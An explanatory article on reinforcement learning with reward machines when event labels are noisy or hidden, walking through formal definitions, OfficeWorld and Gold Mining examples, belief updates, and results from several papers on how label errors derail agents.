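# Reinforcement learning with reward machines when events are detected unreliably or cannot be observed

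## What is a reward machine, and what does it assume about detecting events?

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A reward machine (RM) specifies that reward for tasks with several stages. It is a finite-state machine, which is a small set of states with arrows between them. When a particular event happens in the environment, the machine follows the matching arrow to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. Toro Icarte and co-authors proposed reward machines in 2018, and *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) later gave a cleaner definition and several learning methods that use it.

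A reward machine changes state correctly only if it receives accurate information about which events have happened. In a simulated grid, the programmer can get this information directly from the simulator. A robot has to rely on cameras and classifiers, which make mistakes, and some events happen where no sensor can detect them.

### Decision processes and rewards that depend on the past

The usual model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, and a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent sees the state, picks an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action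 in each state. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

A task is Markov if the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Many ordinary tasks have rewards that don't meet this condition. If the task is to fetch coffee and bring it to an office, the agent should get a reward for arriving at the office only if it picked up the coffee first. A reward that depends on the history in this way is non-Markovian.

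### The formal definition

A proposition is a statement about the environment that is true or false at a given step, such as "the agent is at the coffee machine". Call the set of propositions $\mathcal{P}$. A label is the set of propositions that are true at one step, so a label is an element of $2^{\mathcal{P}}$, the collection of all subsets of $\mathcal{P}$. The version that most examples use, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call a simple reward machine, has five parts:

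- a finite set $U$ of states;
- an initial state $u_0$ in $U$;
- a set $F$ of terminal states, which end the task;
- a transition function $\delta_u : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to U \cup F$, which gives the next RM state;
- a reward function $\delta_r : U \times 2^{\mathcal{P}} \to \mathbb{R}$, which gives the payment.

(In the general version, $\delta_r$ assigns to each RM state a whole reward function over environment transitions. That lets a designer charge a robot for the force it applies to its joints, for example. Some later papers also split the terminal states into an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure.)

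A separate labelling function, $L : S \times A \times S \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$, connects the reward machine to the environment by mapping each environment transition to its true label. The machine's five parts are defined without reference to details such as grid coordinates or camera pixels. At each step, the agent takes action $a$ and moves from $s$ to $s'$, and the labelling function returns $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$. The machine then moves from $u$ to $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$ and outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$.

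A reward machine with a single state can express any Markovian reward. With more states, it can express sequences, loops, prohibitions, subtasks that can be done in either order, and anything else that depends on the history only through a finite set of regular expressions. It cannot count without limit, because it has finitely many states.

### The coffee task, step by step

The standard example is OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 cells with coffee machines, a mail room, an office and some decorations that break if the agent steps on them. In the coffee task, the agent must visit a coffee machine and then the office. The reward machine starts in $u_0$ ("no coffee yet") and moves to $u_1$ ("has coffee") when the label contains *coffee*. From $u_1$, it moves to the accepting state $u_A$ and gives a reward of 1 when the label contains *office*. If the label contains a decoration, the machine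 moves from either state to the rejecting state. On any other label, it stays in the same state. Both of these transitions give a reward of 0.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) trace a short path through this grid in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. The agent starts at cell (4, 6), with a coffee machine immediately to its left and the office two cells below.

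| Step | Action | Cell reached | Label | RM state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (4, 6) | { } | $u_0 \to u_0$ | 0 |
| 1 | left | (3, 6) | {coffee} | $u_0 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 2 | right | (4, 6) | { } | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | down | (4, 5) | { } | $u_1 \to u_1$ | 0 |
| 4 | down | (4, 4) | {office} | $u_1 \to u_A$ | 1 |

The sequence of labels in the fourth column is the trace of the episode. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the return from the starting cell is $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, since the only reward comes with the fourth action.

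If the agent instead skips the coffee and goes down twice, the trace is { }, { }, {office}, the machine never leaves $u_0$, and the reward is 0. Both episodes end with the same move, down from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but the task requires a different reward for it in each. A reward function $r(s, a, s')$ can't do this because it gives the move a single value. Position alone is also not enough for the agent to choose the right action. In the table, the agent passes through (4, 6) twice, and it should go left the first time and down the second.

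Adding the RM state removes the conflict. The move down from (4, 5) gives a reward of 1 when the machine is in $u_1$ and 0 when it is in $u_0$. More generally, the pair $(s, u)$ behaves like the state of an ordinary MDP. The agent moves from $(s, u)$ to $(s', u')$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$ if $u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s'))$, and with probability 0 otherwise. The RM state records only the part of the past on which the reward depends.

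### What the structure gains

Standard algorithms work again when the policy $\pi(a \mid s, u)$ takes the RM state $u$ as an extra input. These include Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state, and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), which trains a neural-network policy through repeated updates and limits how far each one can shift the policy. Any guarantee that an algorithm finds an optimal policy in an MDP carries over.

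An agent can learn more from a reward machine by inspecting it than by treating it as one more input. After each move, the agent can work out what the machine would have done from every one of its states, and learn from all of those cases at once. For example, an agent that enters the office by accident without coffee still learns how to reach the office, which it will need later. Toro Icarte and colleagues call this counterfactual experience. They tested it on a simulated cheetah-like robot that earns a reward for each lap between two points. A standard deep-learning method did no better than random behaviour in 30 million steps, but the same method with counterfactual experience averaged nine laps an episode by the end of training.

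Reward shaping adds small intermediate rewards so that the agent doesn't have to complete the whole task by chance before it gets any signal. The method assigns each RM state a potential $\Phi(u)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(u') - \Phi(u)$ to the reward at each step. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potentials from the machine alone. For the coffee task with $\gamma = 0.9$, the potentials are $-0.9$ for $u_0$, $-1$ for $u_1$ and 0 for the terminal states, so each idle step adds 0.09 before the coffee and 0.10 after it. Even breaking a decoration immediately adds 0.9 or 1.0. The ranking of policies, and therefore the optimum, stays the same because the discounted additions total 0.9 over any episode.

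The arrows of the machine also split a task into subtasks. For "deliver coffee and mail", the agent can learn one policy for getting the coffee, another for getting the mail, and a higher-level policy that picks between them. Learning this way tends to be fast at first, but it can lead to a worse solution because the coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a farther one would shorten the whole trip.

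### The assumption about labels

Each of these gains relies on $L$. The agent needs the label to know its RM state, and counterfactual experience uses the same label to update the estimates for every RM state. The standard theory assumes that the agent receives a correct label at every step.

Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, describe the two usual ways of justifying this assumption: the agent has a map of which propositions hold where, or it has sensors that detect them without error. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such map, and real sensors misclassify things. Even where the assumption holds, a user has to write a labelling function for each environment and task, as Krug and Neider (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*. Parac and Ardon (2026), in *RM-VLM*, call the labelling function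 an oracle and replace it with a vision-language model (a neural network that answers questions about images). They treat that model's answers as noisy, because one wrong label can put the machine in the wrong state.

Without trustworthy labels, the agent no longer knows $u$, even if it can see its own position perfectly. The standard model for an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives only an observation that depends on the environment's true state. Such an agent can keep a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility given everything observed so far, such as 0.7 that the machine is in $u_1$ and 0.3 that it is still in $u_0$. Alternatively, it can use a recurrent policy, a neural network that carries an internal memory from one step to the next and learns during training what to remember. Recurrent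 PPO trains such policies, and several of the experiments on noisy labels use it as a baseline without access to the reward machine.

### Four ways the labels can fail

How the agent should handle an uncertain label depends on why it is uncertain, and especially on whether observing again would reduce the uncertainty.

A sensor may err independently at each step. Parac and colleagues give the OfficeWorld agent a coffee sensor that fires 99% of the time when there is coffee and correctly stays off 99% of the time when there is none. Only 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so there is a little over one false alarm for every two true ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that coffee is present after a single firing is only about 0.65. If the errors are independent from step to step, a second firing in the same cell raises this to above 0.99.

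Repeating an observation does not correct a persistent misclassification. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to finding gold in a cell that holds pyrite. Because this estimate depends only on the cell, the robot would get the same 0.6 each time if it dug there ten times.

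Other facts are hidden from the agent. In another of Li and colleagues' environments, a car must fetch a package and drive home through an intersection with a traffic light. The car has only a forward-facing camera, and however sharp that camera is, it does not show the colour of the light when the car reverses through the intersection. The car therefore cannot tell whether the proposition "ran a red light" has just become true.

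Lastly, the labels may form a fixed map that the agent doesn't yet know. Verginis and colleagues use a ten-cell office environment in which the agent must bring coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. On one successful path, the true labels are { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, and the machine outputs a reward of 1 at the end. The agent's current map wrongly places an obstacle in the coffee cell and a second office along the way, so it reads the same path as { }, {coffee, obstacle}, { }, {office}, {office}. Given those labels, the machine enters its failure state at the second step and stays there, even though the environment gives the reward. No other reward machine could fix this, because two cells on the path now have the label *office* and only one of them gives a reward. But the true map doesn't change while the agent explores, so new measurements can correct the old ones,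 which distinguishes this case from the pyrite example.

Real systems will mix these. Verginis and colleagues' agent, for one, learns its fixed map through a sensor that makes errors.

Two extensions of the reward machine address a different problem, noise in the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2022) makes the reward for each transition random but keeps the labels and the changes of RM state exact. In its example, a miner delivers ore to a market where prices fluctuate. *Learning Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Stochastic Reward Processes* (Velasquez, Beckus and colleagues, 2021; later papers cite it under Dohmen's name) makes the change of RM state random instead. In its example, an office coffee machine has a 10% chance of producing weak coffee, and delivering it gives a reward of 0 even though the label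 *coffee* was correct.

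## What problem does the agent face when it cannot see the true labels?

The reward depends on what actually happened, even when the agent is unsure what that was. If the car ran a red light, for example, the reward reflects that whether or not the agent detected it. Li and colleagues formally define this problem as a Noisy Reward Machine Environment and prove that it is equivalent to a POMDP in which the RM state is part of what the agent cannot see.

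### The Noisy Reward Machine Environment

The definition has four parts:

- an environment with states $S$, observations $O$, actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, observation probabilities $\omega(o \mid s)$ and starting probabilities $\mu(s)$, but no reward function of its own;
- a reward machine with states $U$, initial state $u_0$ and the functions $\delta_u$ and $\delta_r$;
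- the true labelling function $L$, which the agent cannot consult;
- an abstraction model $M$, which the agent can consult at every step.

The abstraction model takes the agent's history of observations and actions, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, and returns an output $z_t = M(h_t)$, which can be a best guess at the label, a probability for each possible label, or a probability for each RM state. The model can be a classifier trained for the task or a pretrained model, such as the vision-language model that Parac and Ardon use. It is much easier to obtain than $L$ because it works from what the agent has observed and does not always have to be correct.

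The agent has more information in training than in deployment:

| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Observations and the agent's own actions | yes | yes |
| Outputs of the abstraction model | yes | yes |
| True rewards | yes, to improve the policy | no |
| True labels | only to train the abstraction model, if at all | no |

The policy has the form $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, z_0, \dots, z_t)$. The learning algorithm uses rewards to adjust the policy during training, but the policy never takes them as input.

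In Li and colleagues' experiments, the simulator supplies the true rewards, and they leave training without true rewards to future work. For three of their four environments, they also trained the abstraction models on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour that included the true labels and RM states. The trained agent can therefore act without labels, but its training in those environments relied on labelled data. Parac and colleagues note the same requirement for methods that estimate the RM state with a recurrent network.

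### The Gold Mining Problem

Li and colleagues' running example is the mining robot that cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite. It works in a four-by-four grid, where it always sees its own position and can move in the four compass directions or dig. All four cells in the rightmost column contain gold, two cells in the second column contain pyrite, and the depot is in the bottom-left corner. The proposition *gold* is true when the robot digs in the rightmost column, and *depot* is true when it is at the depot.

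The robot's abstraction model gives each cell a probability of yielding gold. Li and colleagues set this probability to 0.8 for each of the four gold cells, 0.6 and 0.3 for the two pyrite cells, and 0 for the other ten. The model always recognises the depot correctly.

The robot must dig up gold and then take it to the depot. The reward machine starts in $u^{(0)}$ and moves to $u^{(1)}$ when the robot digs up gold. (Superscripts name the machine's states, and subscripts count time steps.) The episode ends when the robot reaches the depot. The reward is 1 if the machine is in $u^{(1)}$ and 0 if it is still in $u^{(0)}$, as it is when the robot has dug up only pyrite. The experiments also subtract 0.02 from the reward for each movement, which gives the robot a reason to prefer nearby cells.

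With the true labels, a policy $\pi(a \mid s, u)$ solves this easily by finding gold in $u^{(0)}$ and heading for the depot in $u^{(1)}$. Without them, the robot has to use its history, because its position is the same before and after a dig.

### The equivalent POMDP

Li and colleagues make the pair $(s, u)$ the hidden state of a new POMDP. Its actions and observations are those of the original environment, and the other parts are as follows, where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

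$$p'\big((s', u') \mid (s, u), a\big) = p(s' \mid s, a)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) = u'\big]$$

$$r'\big((s, u), a, (s', u')\big) = \delta_r\big(u, L(s, a, s')\big)$$

$$\omega'\big(o \mid (s, u)\big) = \omega(o \mid s)$$

$$\mu'(s, u) = \mu(s)\;\mathbb{1}[u = u_0]$$

The transitions and rewards are the same as when the agent sees the labels. Only the observation probabilities differ, and $u$ appears on the left side of their equation but not on the right. The RM state $u$ affects the reward but does not directly affect what the agent observes, so the agent can learn about $u$ only by learning about the environment.

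An error about a proposition matters only if it changes the agent's estimate of $u$. In the coffee task, once the agent has its coffee, falsely detecting coffee does no harm because the machine's transitions from $u_1$ do not depend on that proposition.

An earlier workshop paper, *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), defines separate versions of this POMDP for two cases. In the first, the agent sees $s$ and only $u$ is hidden, as in Gold Mining. In the second, $s$ is partly hidden too, as for the car with the forward-facing camera.

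### The exact belief about progress

If the agent knew every part of this POMDP, Bayes' rule would give it the correct belief. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Machines*, state the standard update for a belief over environment states. Applied to pairs, it starts from

$$b_0(s, u) \propto \omega(o_0 \mid s)\,\mu(s)\,\mathbb{1}[u = u_0]$$

and after each action $a_t$ and observation $o_{t+1}$ becomes

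$$b_{t+1}(s', u') \propto \omega(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_{s, u} p(s' \mid s, a_t)\;\mathbb{1}\big[\delta_u(u, L(s, a_t, s')) = u'\big]\; b_t(s, u).$$

The sum distributes the old belief's probability for each pair $(s, u)$ among the pairs that can follow it, and the true label of the transition determines the next RM state. The factor in front then gives more weight to environment states that make the new observation likely. Finally, the agent rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

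To get the probability of each RM state, the agent sums out the environment state:

$$\Pr(u_t = u \mid h_t) = \sum_{s} b_t(s, u).$$

Li and colleagues write the same quantity as an average over every trajectory of states that could have produced the history. Each trajectory determines a single RM state and is weighted by its probability given the history. The filter computes the same number one step at a time. The result doesn't depend on the agent's policy, because the history already includes the agent's actions.

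In Gold Mining, the exact filter always puts probability 1 on a single RM state. The robot sees its position and the gold is always in the same column, so the true labelling function $L$ determines the RM state from the history. The 0.6 is an error in the robot's model of $L$, and it doesn't affect the exact filter, which uses $L$ itself.

A small change to the game makes the filter useful. Suppose a certain cell contains either gold (probability 0.6) or pyrite (0.4), chosen at random before each episode, and the robot cannot see which. The cell's contents are now part of the hidden environment state. The robot can run a chemical test on the cell, which comes out positive 90% of the time if the cell contains gold and 20% of the time if it contains pyrite.

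| | gold, $u^{(0)}$ | gold, $u^{(1)}$ | pyrite, $u^{(0)}$ | $\Pr(u^{(1)})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before digging | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| After one dig | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After a second dig | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After a positive test | 0 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The second dig changes nothing, because if the machine is still in $u^{(0)}$ after the first dig, the cell must contain pyrite, and digging there again won't produce gold. The robot tests only the cell, but the result also changes its belief about the task, because each pair links the cell's contents to the RM state. A robot that kept only the last column of the table would lose this link.

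### Why the agent can rarely compute it

The update needs $p$, $\omega$, $\mu$ and $L$. A reinforcement learning agent usually has no model of its environment, and in this problem $L$ is hidden by definition.

The number of states is another obstacle. In the coffee task, 108 cells and four RM states give 432 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. But the number of environment states is far larger when each state has to describe everything a camera might see, and with continuous positions the sum becomes an integral that rarely has a usable formula. The reward machine adds little to this problem, since it only multiplies the number of environment states by the number of RM states.

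Tracking the propositions instead of the full environment state doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues point out in the workshop paper that the propositions at different steps depend on each other, so in general the agent may need a single joint distribution over their values at all steps so far. With four propositions and 20 steps, that distribution covers 80 yes-or-no variables and more than $10^{24}$ combinations.

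Li and colleagues wanted to compare their methods against the true belief, but found it hard to determine exactly even in small grid environments, so they built an approximation by hand. Whenever the car crossed without being sure of the light's colour, they assigned the same 0.36 probability that it had run a red light, which is the long-run chance that the light is red. An exact filter would also have used how long ago the car last saw the light and what colour it was then.

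Even an agent with the exact belief would have to find a good policy for the POMDP, which is itself a hard problem.

### What changes the optimal behaviour and what does not

Li and colleagues prove three theorems about the best possible policy. They call two problems equivalent if the policies of one can be paired with the policies of the other so that paired policies earn the same expected return and behave identically after the same history.

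A Noisy Reward Machine Environment is equivalent to the POMDP over pairs $(s, u)$. The outputs $z_0, \dots, z_t$ are a function of the history, so any policy that uses both the history and the outputs can be rewritten as one that uses the history alone and computes the outputs from it. Conversely, any policy for the POMDP also works in the Noisy Reward Machine Environment without using the outputs.

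**The choice of abstraction model does not change the optimal behaviour.** Suppose a policy relies on an excellent model $M$, but the agent has only a useless model $M'$, which returns the same output at every step. The agent's policy can still compute what $M$ would have returned, because it has the same history to work from.

This theorem depends on $M$ being a function of the history, so it covers only models that process what the agent has already observed. The coffee sensor that errs independently at each step gives the agent new evidence with each reading, so its readings belong in the observation $o_t$. A more accurate sensor would change $\omega$ and possibly the optimal policy.

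Li and colleagues' framework also differs in what counts as an observation from a later one, the noisy labelled MDP of Parac and colleagues. In the later framework, the agent sees the environment state and gets a separate probability for each proposition, based only on that proposition's sensor. The agent is also assumed to always know whether the episode has ended and whether it reached the goal, which can reveal the true labels. For example, if the agent enters the office after a coffee alarm and the episode continues, the alarm must have been false. In Li and colleagues' framework, the agent has this information only if the designer includes it in the observations.

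**Hiding the labels doesn't change the best possible policy in a fully observable environment, but it can in a partially observable one.** If the agent sees every state, the label $L(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a function of states and actions in its history, so a policy that uses the labels can again be rewritten as one that doesn't. The best plan in Gold Mining is therefore the same with or without labels: go to the rightmost column, dig once and go to the depot. The theorem guarantees that this plan exists as a policy over histories, but the robot still has to discover it from rewards because it doesn't know $L$.

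For partially observable environments, Li and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, $s^{(0)}$ and $s^{(1)}$. The environment starts in each state with probability 0.5 and stays there for the whole episode. The agent gets the same observation in both states. It has two actions, $a^{(0)}$ and $a^{(1)}$, and $a^{(i)}$ earns a reward of 1 in state $s^{(i)}$ and 0 in the other. The proposition $A$ is true whenever the state is $s^{(0)}$.

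Without the labels, the agent learns nothing about the state, so every policy earns 0.5 per step on average, or 5 over ten steps. If the agent sees the label after each action, it still has to guess its first action, but it then knows the state and can earn 1 on every later step, for an average total of 9.5. (Li and colleagues describe this as a reward of 1 on each step, which overlooks the first guess.) No policy in the original problem can match this total, so the two problems are not equivalent.

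The example needs a small change to fit the definition of a simple reward machine. The reward depends on the action as well as the state, and a machine whose only input is $A$ cannot distinguish between actions. We can add a proposition $B$ that is true when the agent chooses $a^{(0)}$. A machine with one state can then give a reward of 1 when $A$ and $B$ are both true or both false. The agent already knows its own actions, so $B$ gives it no new information.

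The example also relies on the policy not receiving its rewards as input. A reward of 1 for $a^{(0)}$ would reveal the state as well as the label does. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, an agent's history in a POMDP should include its past rewards, and that a designer can include them by making the reward part of the observation. Adding the reward would remove the gap in this example after the first step.

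It wouldn't help the car at the traffic light, though. In the 2022 version of that task, driving home with the package gives a reward of 1 if the car has never run a red light and −1 if it has. The episode ends either way. After reversing through the intersection, the car would do better to stay away from home if it has run a red light, but the only reward that could reveal this comes when it gets home.

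### Why the abstraction model still matters

The theorems describe the best possible policy, which training may never find. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, and an agent whose policy takes only the history as input has to use rewards to learn which of many past events were important. A belief over RM states summarizes the part of the past that affects future rewards in a few probabilities.

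For this reason, Li and colleagues split the agent into two parts. An inference module uses the abstraction model's outputs to estimate a belief $\tilde{u}_t$ over RM states, and a policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, \tilde{u}_t)$ chooses the action. If the estimate is accurate, the learning problem is close to the easier one in which the agent sees the RM state. Recurrent PPO, which had no such estimate, made little progress in the three environments where they tried it, even though a recurrent policy can in principle use the whole history.

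A poor estimate can also rule out good behaviour. The theorem about the choice of abstraction model assumes that the policy can use the full history, but practical policies often can't. In the 2022 experiments on the car and on a household robot, Li and colleagues gave most policies only the current observation and the estimated belief, so that the belief had to serve as the agent's memory. Suppose the mining robot's policy had the same two inputs, and its model assigned probability 1 to "gold" after a dig in either a pyrite cell or a gold cell. On the way back, the robot's inputs would be the same in both cases, so training could not teach it to turn around in one and carry on in the other. With such restricted policies, the choice of model affects the best result the agent can reach. In Gold Mining, robots with different inference modules learned different digging habits.

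### Reward machines as memory

Researchers had used reward machines in partially observable environments before this framework, but with labels that the agent could always determine. In work first published in 2019, Toro Icarte and colleagues define the labelling function over observations, $L : O \times A \times O \to 2^{\mathcal{P}}$ (with a blank observation and action before the first step). The agent can compute this label itself, so it always knows the RM state. The rest of the environment is hidden, and the machine helps the agent remember what it has learned about the environment. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that with such a labelling function, the agent can run the machine exactly as it would in a fully observable environment.

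One example is the cookie domain, which has three rooms off a hallway. Pressing a button in the orange room makes a cookie appear at random in the green or the blue room, and eating the cookie earns a reward of 1. The agent sees only the room it is in. A reward machine with one state can produce the right rewards, since the agent observes when it eats a cookie, but it doesn't help the agent remember anything. A machine with four states does much better, with one state each for "no cookie", "a cookie in the green or blue room", "a cookie in the green room" and "a cookie in the blue room". If the agent presses the button and then finds the blue room empty, the machine moves to "a cookie in the green room".

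Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict the future as well as the whole history does:

$$\Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_0, a_0, \dots, o_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t \mid o_t, u_t, a_t).$$

They prove that a policy that is optimal given the observation and the state of a perfect machine is also optimal for the POMDP. They also prove that a perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs about the environment. The machine in the proof has one state for each belief, and its transitions match the Bayes update. The four-state cookie machine is an exact filter of this kind, stored as a finite table. With a noisy sensor, the agent can usually reach infinitely many beliefs, because each new reading can produce a probability it has never held.

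Partial observability also makes counterfactual experience less reliable. If the agent enters the blue room and finds it empty, it can calculate what the machine would have done from the state "a cookie in the blue room". But an agent in that state could never have found the room empty, so learning from this experience biases the estimates for that state.

The designer of a task for this kind of agent can use only propositions whose truth the agent can determine from its observations and actions. The agent can determine whether it ate a cookie, but not whether the car ran a red light while reversing. Li and colleagues define labels over the hidden states so that the reward can depend on facts the agent cannot determine. As a result, their agent no longer knows for certain which state the reward machine is in.

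## What goes wrong when a detector's output is taken as fact?

The simplest way to run a reward machine without the true labels is to feed it the detector's best guess at each step, as if that guess were correct. Li and colleagues call this method Naive. It needs an abstraction model $M$ that returns a single label, and it keeps a single estimate $\hat{u}_t$ of the RM state:

$$\hat{u}_0 = u_0, \qquad \hat{u}_{t+1} = \delta_u\big(\hat{u}_t, M(h_{t+1})\big).$$

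If the detector gives probabilities, the agent counts a proposition as true when its probability is at least 0.5. The policy then receives $\hat{u}_t$ instead of the true RM state, so a designer can use existing reward-machine software unchanged.

### How one wrong label spreads

Each estimate depends on the one before it, so one wrong label can make all the later ones wrong. Suppose the OfficeWorld agent's coffee sensor gives a false alarm while the agent walks straight down from its start at (4, 6) to the office.

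| Step | Cell | True label | Detector's output | True RM state | Estimated RM state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 6) | { } | { } | $u_0$ | $u_0$ |
| 1 | (4, 5) | { } | {coffee} | $u_0$ | $u_1$ |
| 2 | (4, 4) | {office} | {office} | $u_0$ | $u_A$ |

The detector is wrong only at step 1, but the estimate is still wrong at step 2. The machine has no transition from $u_1$ back to $u_0$, because an agent with correct labels would never need one. After step 1, the estimate becomes correct again only if the agent visits a real coffee machine, and an agent that acts as if it already has coffee has no reason to go there. The episode continues after step 2, which is evidence that the estimate is wrong, but the Naive update can't use it because the update depends only on labels.

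Small error rates add up over a long episode. Suppose a false positive advances the machine irreversibly, the detector gives one with probability 0.01 at each step, errors are independent, and the real event never happens. The probability of at least one false advance in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

With a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, the probability of at least one false positive passes one half at step 69. Keeping it below 5% over 100 steps would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 2,000. The coffee sensor of Parac and colleagues has the 1% rate. When it fires once, the probability that coffee is present is 0.65, so rounding accepts every firing as true. If the errors are persistent, as with the pyrite, the risk grows with the number of different places the agent visits, and waiting in one place does not increase it.

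A false negative, which makes the agent repeat a subtask, is often less harmful than a false positive, which makes it skip one. If the coffee sensor misses a real coffee machine, the agent can try again, and the chance of two misses in a row is 1 in 10,000. But the agent may never move on if the detector misses the event every time, or if the event cannot happen twice, as when the agent has already picked up the only package. For a proposition that records a violation, such as running a red light, a false negative is the dangerous error because the agent carries on as if it had done nothing wrong.

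### Noise after training

A wrong label does not always make the agent fail. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often it does in two grid environments. In each environment, they trained ten agents using QRM (Q-learning with counterfactual experience), with correct labels and a handwritten reward machine. They then tested each agent with corrupted labels on 1,000 episodes of up to 500 steps. At a noise level of 10%, for example, each label had a 10% chance of losing one of its propositions or having it replaced by a random one.

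In CookieWorld, the cookie domain of Toro Icarte and co-authors, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the first room, sometimes with an arrow, shows the agent which symbol to collect and in which room. The agent gets a reward of 1 for the correct choice and −1 for any other.

| Noise level | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
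| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

A successful CookieWorld episode takes about 36 steps. At 1% noise, roughly 30% of episodes of that length contain at least one altered label, but fewer than 2% of episodes failed. Most of the altered labels must therefore have been harmless. Some would not have changed the RM state, and later events can correct the agent's estimate of that state. For example, pressing the button again replaces the cookie, so an earlier error about its location no longer matters. The agents that failed were stuck rather than slow, since their episodes all ran to the 500-step limit, while successful episodes averaged only 45 steps even at 50% noise.

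In SymbolWorld, the agent reads its instruction at the start, and labeling errors matter mostly at that moment. If noise changes the club to a spade when the agent first sees it, the reward machine enters the branch for collecting a spade and stays there even if every later label is correct. Every failure in this environment came from collecting the wrong symbol. Nodari and Cerutti attribute the small drop in success partly to the precise timing such an error needs. Random noise rarely alters the label at the right step, but an attacker who could choose which label to alter would need to alter only one.

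These agents encountered noise only after training, so they had no chance to adapt to it. In the bachelor's thesis *Reward Machines: Effects of Noisy Labelling Functions in Complex Grid Environments in Reinforcement Learning*, Andro Erdelez instead trained six variants of reward-machine algorithms at noise levels from 0% to 90%. Performance fell gradually in OfficeWorld. In a harder task with five subtasks, it fell steeply at 10% noise for every variant that could learn the task at 0% noise. The worst-affected variant's average reward fell by about 0.7, where the optimal policy scores 1. But the corrupted labels also determined the rewards and could end an episode, so the agents were learning from wrong rewards as well as losing track of the task.

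### Why true rewards do not cure the Gold Mining failure

Li and colleagues tested Naive under better conditions, in which agents trained with the faulty detector but received the true rewards. In Gold Mining, the detector gives one pyrite cell a 0.6 probability of yielding gold, and Naive rounds this up to 1. The trained robot typically digs at this nearby cell and goes straight to the depot, where it earns nothing.

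A much better policy would be for the robot to walk past the pyrite, dig in the rightmost column and go home. It would need only its position and the estimated RM state, because the detector gives all four gold cells a probability of 0.8, which Naive correctly rounds up. This policy would earn more true reward, but the training doesn't find it.

This probably happens because digging earns no immediate reward in either kind of cell, so Q-learning bases its estimate of a dig's value on the estimated value of the situation that follows. After digging up either gold or pyrite, the robot is in estimated state $u^{(1)}$, and all routes home end in the same few cells near the depot. The value estimates for those cells therefore average deliveries that earn 1 with deliveries that earn 0.

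From the pyrite cell, fetching real gold takes four extra moves, which reduce the return by 0.08 in movement penalties and slightly more through discounting. If most of the robot's recent deliveries contained real gold, its value estimates near the depot are high, and digging up the pyrite looks better because it takes fewer moves. Once the robot switches to pyrite, its failures lower those estimates and real gold looks better again. Nothing in the training therefore makes the robot settle on the right choice.

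The robot does have a memory that could separate the two cases. Li and colleagues gave it six extra inputs $m_1, \dots, m_6$, one for each cell where the detector allows some chance of gold, and each records whether the robot has already mined that cell. But they approximated the value of each action $a$ at position $s$ by a sum. For Naive, which puts all its probability on one RM state, the sum is

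$$Q = Q_1(\hat{u}) + Q_2(s, \hat{u}, a) + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} Q_3(s, \hat{u}, m_i, a).$$

As written, this formula uses the same function $Q_3$ for all six cells, so the result depends on how many cells the robot has mined but not on which ones. It gives the same result for one dig in pyrite as for one dig in gold. Even with a separate $Q_3$ for each cell, a sum could not fully express "at least one of these cells contained gold", because mining a second gold cell would add to the total without earning extra reward.

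A full table would avoid this problem. The robot's position and the six memory inputs determine whether it has gold, so Q-learning could use them to find the best policy, given enough exploration and a suitable learning rate. With 16 positions, 64 possible memories and five actions, the table would have 5,120 entries.

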